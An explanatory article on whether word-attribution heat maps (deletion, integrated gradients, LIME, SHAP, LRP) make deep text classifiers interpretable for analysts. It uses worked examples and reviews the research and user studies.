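# Do heat-map explanations make deep text classifiers interpretable enough for analysts?

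## Text classifiers, heat maps and what analysts need from them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are a familiar example. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) also lists identifying a text's language, working out who wrote it, and judging whether a review is favourable. Many people now have to act on such labels in their work. A security analyst receives emails labelled "phishing", a content moderator receives posts labelled "abusive", and a fact-checker receives claims with a verdict attached. The label usually comes with a probability but no reason. Heat maps are a widely offered remedy. They colour the words of the document according to how much each one contributed to the label.

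### From word counts to language models

The simplest classifiers count words. *Language Models for Text Classification* (Raschka, 2026) describes the usual method, the "bag of words", which turns a document into a list of counts, one for each word in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000 counts, nearly all of them zero. The counts don't record word order, so "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" produce identical lists. Raschka still uses a bag of words with logistic regression, the weighted sum described next, as the baseline for every text classification problem because it is so easy to implement.

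The classifier scores a new document with a weighted sum, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the x's are the word counts. A training algorithm learns the weight w for each word, and one extra number b, the bias, from documents that people have labelled by hand. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability, which is above one half when the score is above zero. As an invented example, a phishing filter has weights for only three words and receives the message "Urgent: verify your account before the meeting".

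| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| verify | 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| meeting | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| (bias) | | | −1.5 |
| Score | | | +1.0 |

A score of +1.0 is a phishing probability of 0.73, so the filter labels the message as phishing. A heat map of the message would show "urgent" and "verify" in red and "meeting" in blue, with the depth of colour set by the last column. This heat map is an exact explanation. An empty message scores −1.5, the real one scores +1.0, and the three contributions add up to the difference of 2.5. The empty message is called the reference input, and the adding-up property is called completeness. Deleting "verify" lowers the score by exactly 2.0, which reduces the probability to 0.27 and reverses the label. "Verify" also has the same weight in every other message, so an analyst who has seen enough of these maps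 knows the whole filter. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of explanation ante hoc, meaning that the same model supplies both the prediction and the reason for it.

Even here, the exactness applies only to the score, not to the probability. In a message that scores +5, deleting "verify" only moves the probability from 0.993 to 0.953. The exactness also depends on the inputs being words. Jurafsky and Martin give an example of a film review classifier with six inputs, one of which is the logarithm of the review's length. It gives the review a 0.70 probability of being positive. Length contributes +2.9 to the total score of 0.83, and without it the probability would be about 0.11, but a heat map would not show this effect because it colours only the words.

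Deep classifiers replace the counts with numbers that are far harder to interpret. The standard type is a fine-tuned transformer, a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and recomputes each token's representation, layer after layer, from the tokens around it. Developers start from a network that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text, such as BERT or one of its relatives, and train it further on labelled documents. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) uses the usual construction, in which a linear layer sits on top of a single vector that summarises the document. The last step is still a weighted sum, but it adds up learned numbers that each depend on the whole text, and none of them stands for a word.

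The other deep option in 2026 is a large language model (LLM), which needs no task-specific training. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) explains that it needs a prompt and a way to turn the generated text, or the token probabilities where they are available, into a label. Which option is better depends on the task. Valdes Gonzalez compared fine-tuned BERT-type models with two prompted LLMs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On sorting news by topic, the best fine-tuned model scored 94.6 and the best prompted one 91.4. On film reviews, prompting did better, 96.5 to 94.8. A million news classifications cost between $6 and $10 with the fine-tuned models and between $276 and $1,272 with the LLMs. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted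 LLMs matched or beat fine-tuned models overall but were at least three times slower, and that fine-tuning was still worthwhile for topic and genre. Newer models have since overtaken those in both comparisons, so the accuracy figures probably understate what prompting can do now. Smaller models are still used because they cost less. Raschka, writing in September 2026, thought that even Jev, a new and fast general-purpose classifier, would probably not beat a special-purpose one on a narrow, well-defined problem.

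### Why colouring words stops being exact

In a deep network, the effect of a word depends on the other words. Suppose a network gives a review a score of 0 when it contains neither "not" nor "bad", −0.5 with "not" alone, −2 with "bad" alone, and +1.5 with "not bad". Deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the score from +1.5 to −0.5, so by this measure "bad" contributed +2. Adding "bad" to the review with neither word lowers the score by 2, which makes its contribution −2, and the average of the two is zero. A heat map could therefore defensibly colour "bad" as positive, negative or neutral, and nothing in the network determines which is right. This ambiguity could not arise in the phishing filter, where deleting a word and adding it always gave the same contribution.

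Trained text classifiers can respond to a pair of words differently than to each word alone. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) ran the sentence "this movie was not bad" through two sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a simpler network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. The results differed because of how the networks handled word pairs. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" together raised the score, though "bad" is a negative word. The simpler network had mostly picked up negative pairs such as "movie bad".

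They also give a case in which word scores fail completely. A network has two on/off inputs, and its output is high when exactly one of them is on. Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, gives the same scores when both inputs are off as when both are on. Both cases have the same output as the reference input, so completeness requires the scores to add up to zero, and if the network treats the two inputs alike, each score is zero. The map is blank in both cases, although in the first neither input is on and in the second two strong influences have cancelled out.

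Research on LLM internals points the same way. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts of the form "an animal that is not an amphibian is a …". The word "not" can go with any concept, so it carries no information about the answer by itself. In two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the middle layers build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes solids and liquids. They also found that later components counteract this by promoting the plain association, which is why a model may complete "an animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The study tested sentence completion rather than document classification, but it suggests that a transformer can process a phrase as a unit and word by word at the same time, and a reader cannot tell from the text which prevailed.

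Attribution methods can miss such phrases. In a negative film review containing the words "very little positive", *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows one method marking the whole phrase, while others tend to pick out "positive" or a neighbouring word. The example is hand-picked, but an analyst who saw "positive" highlighted as the reason for a negative label would reasonably be confused. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute scores for pairs of words, but these are hard to draw because a document of 300 tokens has 44,850 pairs, compared with 300 single scores.

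### Explanations after the fact

A deep classifier has no word weights to read off, so word scores have to be obtained another way. A post-hoc explanation is computed for an already trained model without changing it. An attribution score is a number for how much one token contributed to one prediction, according to one method. Some methods delete words, others use the network's gradients or fit a simpler model around the document, and their scores may differ. A heat map, also known as a saliency map or highlighting, is the text coloured by these scores.

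In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. They argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by looking at a heat map, because someone who knew what the model had used would not need the map. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. Finally, they describe, without endorsing it, the assumption behind the use of heat maps, which is that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another. The phishing filter meets this assumption exactly, but "not bad" violates it because "not" changes what "bad" contributes.

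Jacovi and Goldberg give an imaginary, deliberately extreme example of a map that is plausible but unfaithful. The system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to accept labels that come with sensible-looking maps and to doubt the rest, and their decisions improve. But the highlighted words have nothing to do with the prediction, so a user who took them for the model's reasons would be wrong every time. In practice, the pattern need not be this extreme. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how good the maps look and how often the model is right will help users somewhat.

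### Four uses and a test for each

Whether a heat map is enough depends on what the analyst wants it for. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) built a separate experiment for each of three purposes: revealing how a model behaves, justifying its predictions and helping people with uncertain cases. The first purpose covers two different jobs, predicting the model's behaviour and finding its faults. Separating them gives four uses, each with a different test of whether a heat map is enough.

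An analyst checking one decision has a document and a label and wants to know whether the label is right. The test is decision accuracy, meaning whether people who see the label and the map get more cases right than people who see the label alone. Without that baseline, the map would get credit for the classifier's own accuracy. Wrong labels should be counted separately because a persuasive map can increase over-reliance, which is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong. Written explanations carry the same risk. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found an LLM's written explanations persuasive even when its prediction was incorrect. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran a severe version of the test, using predictions in which the model had low confidence. They showed people the fragments for and against the predicted class, along with the probabilities,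 and asked for the true class. Participants never saw the document, which an analyst normally would. A map can pass this test without being faithful, as the punctuation system would.

**Predicting the model on new texts.** A moderator may want to know whether a filter will catch an insult once people start spelling it with digits. Simulatability tests measure how well a person can predict a model's output. Participants study some explained predictions, then predict what the model will do with texts they have not seen, while a control group does the same without explanations. The texts should be new because highlights on the text in question can give away the label. Other models can stand in for the people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used models this way to test explanations that LLMs wrote of their own answers. It found that the explanations helped on average, but an analyst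 would also want to know that about 7% of those from frontier models, and about 15% of those from two small ones, led every predictor to the wrong answer.

**Finding systematic flaws.** The concern here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a proper reason for it, such as a company's email footer that happened to appear in most of the phishing examples. In flaw-discovery tests, researchers plant a known fault and see whether people with heat maps find it, and how often they report faults in a sound model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used an easier variant, in which people compared a good classifier with a deliberately worse one. For product reviews, they stopped the worse model's training early (F1 of 0.81 against 0.90), and for scientific abstracts, they trained it on too narrow a set of topics (0.85 against 0.94). People saw both models' highlights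 on a text to which both gave the same label, and chose the more reasonable model. This is much easier than naming what is wrong with a single model, and an analyst has no better version of the model to compare with. Faithfulness is essential for finding flaws. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error and lead the developer to correct the wrong thing. A heat map also covers only one document, whereas a shortcut is a pattern across thousands. Cesarini and colleagues found that users thought explanations of a whole model more satisfying and trustworthy than explanations of single predictions, but less practical.

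Analysts may have to justify a decision to the person whose post was deleted, a supervisor or a court. An outsider should be able to confirm that the label depended on the stated reasons and that the relevant rule accepts them as reasons. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiment on justification tests little of this. They showed people only the highlighted fragments and asked which class the document belonged to. A method scored well when the guess matched the model's prediction, even if the prediction was wrong, so the experiment mostly measured plausibility. The law can require more. American lenders who refuse credit must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the regulation and its purpose require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision. They also prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank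 the same two explanations in opposite orders, so an auditor has to say which measure applies and defend the choice.

Some engineers have designed classifiers to be audited. Meta (2026) describes one in its privacy systems that returns, with each label, the rule that matched, a trace of the decision and the versions in use, so that staff can replay the classification later. A heat map doesn't identify a rule, so an official who withholds a memo because "transfer" and "Tuesday" were highlighted in red still has to find the exemption that covers them.

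## How a word gets its score

To give each token an attribution score, a post-hoc method has to compare the document with something else, such as the same document minus a word, an empty text, or a few thousand damaged copies. The methods differ mainly in that comparison, and a two-word review is enough to show the consequences. An invented sentiment classifier gives these scores, where a positive score means a favourable review:

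| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| bad | −3 |
| not bad | +2 |

"Not" and "bad" each lower the score alone, but together they raise it. Every method below has to turn the +2 into one number for each word.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method removes a word, runs the classifier again and records the drop. For word i of a document x,

deletion score = f(x) − f(x without word i).

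Removing "not" lowers the score from 2 to −3, so the word gets 2 − (−3) = 5. Removing "bad" lowers it to −1, so that word gets 2 − (−1) = 3. Both words therefore appear to be strong reasons for a favourable label. The method works on any classifier that returns a score or a probability, including one behind a paid interface, and a document of n words takes n + 1 runs. The shortened document serves as the reference, and the developer has to decide how to remove the word. Some tools delete it, while others replace it with a mask token or a row of zeros, and the classifier may respond differently to each.

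Deleting words one at a time fails when words provide the same evidence. Suppose a classifier gives +2 to any review that contains "superb", "excellent" or both. In a review with both words, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero and the heat map is blank, although the label depends entirely on those two words.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. A word cannot change slightly, but a network first converts each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and those can. Anyone with access to the network's internals can compute the gradient for all of these numbers in one backward pass. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding up the products for a token gives its gradient × input score:

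gradient × input for token i = Σₖ eᵢₖ · ∂f/∂eᵢₖ

where eᵢₖ is the k-th number in the token's embedding. In the phishing filter this product would be the weight times the word count, which was the exact answer there.

The example now needs scores for texts in which a word is only partly present. Let a be the fraction of the embedding of "not" that remains, from 0 (all zeros) to 1 (the ordinary word), let b be the same for "bad", and suppose that the classifier computes

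f(a, b) = −a − 3b + 6ab.

This formula gives the right score for all four texts if a row of zeros counts as an absent word. The gradient for "not" is −1 + 6b and the gradient for "bad" is −3 + 6a. At a = b = 1 they are 5 and 3, the same as the deletion scores. The two methods agree because f is linear in each word when the other is fixed. In a real network f is curved, and the two methods give different numbers.

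Gradient × input can miss a decisive word when the model's output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ as an example. Its output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but at x = 1 the curve is almost flat and the gradient is only 0.034. Similarly, a crude phishing email may contain so much evidence of phishing that small changes barely affect its score, and its most incriminating words would then get hardly any colour.

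Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids the plateau by averaging the gradient over the whole way from a reference input x′ to the document x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a program takes m evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two inputs, computes the gradient at each, and multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the inputs. It then adds up the results within each token's embedding. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference in which every embedding is zero. They concede that this is not a valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

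On the line from the empty text to "not bad", a and b both equal α. The gradient for "not", −1 + 6α, averages 2, and the gradient for "bad", −3 + 6α, averages 0, so these are the two words' scores. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check the sum and add points if it is off. In this example, m points give "not" a score of 2 + 3/m and "bad" a score of 3/m. A single point gives the same scores as gradient × input, 5 and 3. With 20 points the scores are 2.15 and 0.15, and their total is 15% too high. It takes 60 points to get within 5%.

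A word's score depends on the reference as much as on the arithmetic. If the line starts from "bad" instead of the empty text, only "not" changes along the way, so "not" scores 5 and "bad" scores 0. If the line starts from "not", then "bad" scores 3 and "not" scores 0. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example and regard each such answer as valid relative to its own reference.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients both partly measure how the network responds to half-erased words, which never occur in the texts it classifies. Suppose the classifier had instead computed f(a, b) = −a − 3b + 6·max(0, 2a + b − 2). All four texts would keep their scores, so an analyst could not tell the two classifiers apart by submitting documents. Yet gradient × input would now give 11 and 3, and integrated gradients would give 3 and −1.

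### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route with LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. It fits a simple weighted sum, like the phishing filter, to the classifier's behaviour around one document:

1. Make N copies of the document, each with a random selection of words removed. All occurrences of a word go together, so a word that appears three times gets one score.
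2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Pick at most K words, and find the scores φ for them that minimise Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², where g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … and each z is 1 if the copy contains the word and 0 if not.

In a timing example, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a large language model's prediction would take far longer. The copies are random, so a second run can give somewhat different scores.

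"Not bad" has only four possible copies, so the fit can be done by hand. If all four have equal weight, the scores are 2 and 0. If the weight of the empty text falls to zero, the fit passes through the other three texts and the scores become 5 and 3. With weights of 1 for the full text, ½ for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text, the scores are 3.8 and 1.8. Changing σ therefore moves LIME's scores continuously between the first pair and the second, and readers of a heat map seldom learn which value was used.

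The equal-weight fit is also poor, missing the classifier's score by 1.5 on each of the four texts. For "not bad", it predicts +0.5 where the classifier gives +2. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum where the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the document. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the classifier's scores on the copies and showing the result to the user. An analyst who saw an error of 1.5 beside the map would have good reason to distrust the map.

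### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are words. Imagine adding the words of the document to an empty text one at a time in a random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in score at the moment it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ over S of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other words and the fraction is the probability that exactly those words came first. "Not bad" has two orders. If "not" comes first it changes the score by −1, and "bad" then adds 3. If "bad" comes first it changes the score by −3, and "not" then adds 5. The averages are 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad". The zero is again the result of two opposite effects cancelling out. In the review with "superb" and "excellent", where deletion found nothing, each word gets +1.

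An exact calculation requires a score for every subset of words, which is 2ⁿ runs. Twenty words already need more than a million. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the idea practical under the name SHAP. Their Kernel SHAP uses LIME's regression on a sample of copies but changes the weights. A copy with k of the n words kept gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

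where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k words from n. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, which forces the fit to match the classifier on both. For a ten-word document it is 0.1 for a copy with one word missing, 0.1 for a copy with only one word left, and 0.0014 for a copy with five. So Kernel SHAP gives nearly empty texts as much weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME discounts them for being far from the original. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's own weights do not produce Shapley values.

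Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, proved that among methods that explain a prediction with a weighted sum, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The sum must match the classifier's output on the document. An input marked as missing must score zero. If the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other words, that word's score must not fall. The proof is sound, but it assumes an agreed way to define the classifier's output for a text with missing words. One way to do this, used in SHAP, is to average the output over plausible values for the missing words, usually taken from a set of background documents.

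In a weighted sum like the phishing filter, the SHAP score of a word is its weight times the difference between its count in the message and its average count in the background. If "urgent" occurs 0.2 times per message on average, its score in the earlier message is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, not 1.5. If "meeting", with its weight of −1.0, occurs 0.3 times on average, then a message without the word gets +0.3 for lacking it, and a heat map cannot show this score because the word isn't in the text. Common versions of SHAP also fill in missing words as if they were independent of the words that remain. Words in a sentence depend on each other, so many of the texts used to compute the average are nonsense.

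### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. Each neuron hands its relevance to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

where xᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to neuron j. The total stays constant from layer to layer, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) explains in adapting the method from image classifiers to transformers. LRP needs the network's internals, one forward pass, one backward pass and a rule for every type of layer. It has no explicit reference input, but Lundberg and Lee note that it is equivalent to a related method, DeepLIFT, with every neuron's reference value set to zero.

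Applying the rule to the example requires a specific network. The network f = −a − 3b + 6h gives the right four scores, where the hidden neuron h = max(0, a + b − 1) is active only when both words are present. For "not bad", h equals 1, and the output of 2 is the sum of −1 directly from "not", −3 directly from "bad" and 6 from the hidden neuron. The rule above divides that 6 equally between the two words, so "not" scores 2 and "bad" scores 0. But the hidden neuron also contains a constant, −1. If the rule gives the constant a share too, "not" and "bad" each receive 6 from the hidden neuron and the constant receives −6. The words then score 5 and 3, and the −6 is assigned to neither of them.

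LRP can also produce different scores for two networks that give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks, for which integrated gradients produces identical scores. They consider LRP's inconsistency a serious defect, because training the same architecture twice can produce different weights that compute the same function.

### Completeness, linearity and what each score measures

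Completeness, the adding-up property of the phishing filter, requires the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′), which is 2 − 0 = 2 in that example. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. It lets an analyst call a score of 0.8 two fifths of a difference of 2, whereas scores without it show at most an order of importance. But completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total, so scores of 100 and −98 would satisfy it equally well.

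Linearity requires that when a classifier is a weighted sum of two others, each word's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for those two. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote, where a word's score should be the weighted sum of its scores for the individual models.

| Method | "not", "bad" | Access | Runs for n words | Complete | Linear |
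|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5, 3 | outputs | n + 1 | no | yes |
| Gradient × input | 5, 3 | internals | 1 forward, 1 backward | only if the classifier is linear | yes |
| Integrated gradients | 2, 0 | internals | usually 20–300 of each | yes, with enough points | yes |
| LIME | from 2, 0 to 5, 3 | outputs | the developer's choice, e.g. 5,000 | not in general | yes, with fixed copies and no limit on words |
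| Shapley values, SHAP | 2, 0 | outputs | 2ⁿ, or a sample | yes | yes |
| LRP | 2, 0 or 5, 3 | internals | 1 forward, 1 backward | yes, unless constants absorb relevance | if the combined network keeps its parts separate |

Both properties concern a single output, and the map depends on which output is chosen. The word scores above explain the classifier's raw score. A tool could instead explain the probability, which is 0.88 for "not bad" and 0.50 for the empty text. The Shapley values would then be 0.30 for "not" and 0.08 for "bad", so "bad" would change from neutral to slightly positive.

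All the scores in the table are correct, but each method measures something different. Deletion measures how much this document's score would drop without the word. Gradient × input measures the effect of weakening the word slightly and scales it up. Integrated gradients measures the word's share of the score as all the words are phased in together, and a Shapley value averages the effect of adding the word over every order in which the words could be added. LIME gives the word's weight in the simple model that best imitates the classifier near this document, and LRP gives the word's share under a particular rule for dividing the score among the words.

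The right score depends on the analyst's task. A moderator who wants to know whether removing "bad" would change the label needs the deletion score, because without the word the classifier's score falls from +2 to −1 and the label reverses. A moderator who relied on the Shapley value of 0 could wrongly conclude that removing "bad" has no effect. An analyst who has to divide the +2 between the words cannot use deletion scores, because they add up to 8.

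Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a reference of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally, and they call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". Mathematics does not settle the choice, because no method can have every property one might reasonably want, according to a theorem that Sarpong and Commey cite.

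### From scores to colours

Transformers often split a rare word into pieces, each with its own score, and a heat-map tool has to combine these scores before it can colour the word. Suppose "unforgivable" is split into three pieces with scores of −0.5, 2.5 and 0.4. The sum is 2.4, the average is 0.8 and the maximum is 2.5. Only the sum preserves completeness. The average makes long words look less important, and the maximum hides the piece that counted against the label.

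The next choice is what the colours stand for. Sundararajan and colleagues print words with positive scores in red, negative ones in blue and neutral ones in grey. Ribeiro and colleagues colour words by the class they support, with green for "Christianity" and magenta for "Atheism" in a classifier of newsgroup posts. A classifier with more than two classes has a separate map for each, because, as Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, one token can have a different score for every class. A map that uses absolute values shows that a word mattered but not whether it counted for or against the class.

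Scaling can hide differences between methods or create them. Atanasova and colleagues display scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A common way to do this is to subtract the lowest score in the document and divide by the range. Deletion's scores of 5 and 3 then become 1 and 0, and so do the Shapley values of 2 and 0. The two maps look identical, although one method scored "bad" as strongly positive and the other as neutral. Dividing by the largest score instead gives 1 and 0.6 for deletion and 1 and 0 for Shapley values. Either way, the top word in every document gets the full colour. A message whose strongest word scored 0.02 looks as vivid as one whose strongest word scored 2, so the colours don't show that the classifier had almost no evidence.

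Many tools also hide low scores. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) highlights only tokens above 0.5 in its examples, to make them easier to read. Dividing each score by the largest and applying that cut-off highlights both words in the deletion map of "not bad", but only "not" in the Shapley map. LIME limits the number of words to K. Such limits make maps readable, but they can hide a shortcut spread thinly over many words. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for anyone who publishes attributions includes the unit of text, the merging, the sign, the scaling and the threshold. A tool could print all of these in one line under the map.

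### What newer methods change

LRP is hard to apply to transformers because their layers multiply signals together and rescale them, and the basic rule covers neither operation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, where tokens exchange information, and skipped the other main component of each layer. Later versions cover the whole network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses one that works like gradient × input with altered gradient rules and needs only one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) removes some of the manual work by running LRP on the record of operations that standard deep learning software keeps.

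Han, Lee and Lee changed the reference to real training texts for which the classifier gives the label a probability below 0.001. Such texts are easier to defend as references than a row of zeros. At each layer, their method, built for transformer classifiers such as BERT, subtracts the reference text's internal values from the document's and multiplies the difference by the gradient and by the attention weights, whose value as explanations is disputed. It repeats this for 30 stored references per class and averages the maps that do best in a deletion test. For the review "It is very slow.", which BERT classified as negative, an earlier method missed the word "slow" and theirs ranked it first. The method also did better than the other methods tested when Han and colleagues deleted the top-ranked words and measured the drop in probability, but it had already used much the same test to choose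 its maps, which probably accounts for some of the lead.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, point out that a classifier like BERT needs one map per prediction, while a model that writes text needs one for every token it produces. If a generative model answers with a single word such as "phishing", one map for that word is enough. If it writes out its reasoning first, the label also depends on that reasoning, which a map of the email alone leaves out. The prompt's instructions are tokens too, so they also take a share of the scores.

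HETA scores each input token by its influence on one output token. It combines how much attention flows from the input token to the output, how sharply the output's probability curves as the token's embedding changes, and how far the model's predictions shift when the token is masked. The curvature term can detect influence where the gradient is zero. But HETA's scores are never negative, so its maps cannot show evidence against a label. Its results are also hard to interpret, because Pramanik and colleagues report values of up to 5.10 on their own measure, which by their definition cannot exceed 1 for scores of this kind.

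Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) focused on speed in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their method starts with the direction that represents the answer token in the model's internal space, carries it back through the layers with the model's activations held fixed, and scores each input token by how closely its embedding aligns with the result. It needs one forward and one backward pass, however long the text. To test it, they ran the open model Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, blanked out the tokens that each method ranked highest, and tracked the probability of the correct answer. On their summary measure, where lower is better, the new method scored 69.3, integrated gradients 81.3, gradient × input 82.7 and a random ranking 84.4. Gradient × input needs the least computation, but it barely beat chance here, which is a reason to test it before relying on it for a language model. The new method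 did better, but Jantsch and colleagues gave up completeness to keep the calculation stable.

All of these newer methods need access to the model's internals. An analyst whose classifier is a commercial model behind an interface can use only methods that work from outputs, and some interfaces return a label without a probability, which leaves those methods very little to measure. Output-based methods are also expensive. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez measured for language models, a LIME map from 5,000 copies of one news item would cost up to $1.40 with the cheaper model and $6.40 with the more expensive one. Deleting each word of a 300-word item in turn would cost between 8 and 38 cents.

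## The case that heat maps are enough

The defence of heat maps starts with cost, because computing them is far cheaper than replacing a classifier. An organisation can add them to an accurate deep classifier without retraining it, so the labels stay just as accurate. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that a classifier simple enough to understand as a whole is probably unattainable for a task like judging sentiment. The vocabulary is too large for a short set of rules, and words interact, as they do in negation. Their *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) adds that models compact enough for people to follow are usually less accurate on text.

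Explaining one prediction is a smaller task than explaining the whole classifier. In one example, a neural network labelled the sentence "This is not bad" positive, and LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad". The heat map doesn't show that the two words work as a pair, but an English speaker can guess why "bad" counts as positive here.

Heat maps also let staff keep the same display when the organisation changes classifiers, and let developers compare two candidate classifiers in the same format. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that maps of different documents may seem to contradict each other, because a flexible model can use the same word in different ways, and that some legal or ethical purposes may require exact explanations.

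The main argument is that a person can reject a label that rests on an irrelevant word without understanding the network. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The held-out messages came from the same newsgroups, so the accuracy figure didn't reveal the problem.

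### The LIME experiments with people

To find out whether ordinary readers would notice such words, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two support vector machines, classifiers that here worked from single words. They trained one on the original messages and the other on a version with many of the misleading words removed by hand. They also collected 819 web pages on each subject to represent real-world data.

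| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier scored higher on the usual test but did little better than chance on the web pages. Online crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion looked at six documents, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier, side by side. They then said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each of the four conditions had 100 people and combined one of two ways of choosing the words (LIME or a simpler word-removal method) with one of two ways of choosing the documents (at random or by a procedure that covers as many important words as possible). People were good at finding the better classifier in all four conditions, and did best when LIME chose the words and the procedure chose the documents.

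In the second experiment, crowd workers repaired the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten messages, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained it once for each person, showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people, and repeated the process until they had 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that those pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, or about 22 seconds per message including the marking, which is good evidence that heat maps are quick to read. The workers also agreed with each other. With the selected documents, they removed 200 words on average, and 174 of those were each picked by at least half of the workers.

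The third experiment used photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing the explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no control group, so some students may have changed their minds simply because they answered the same questions twice.

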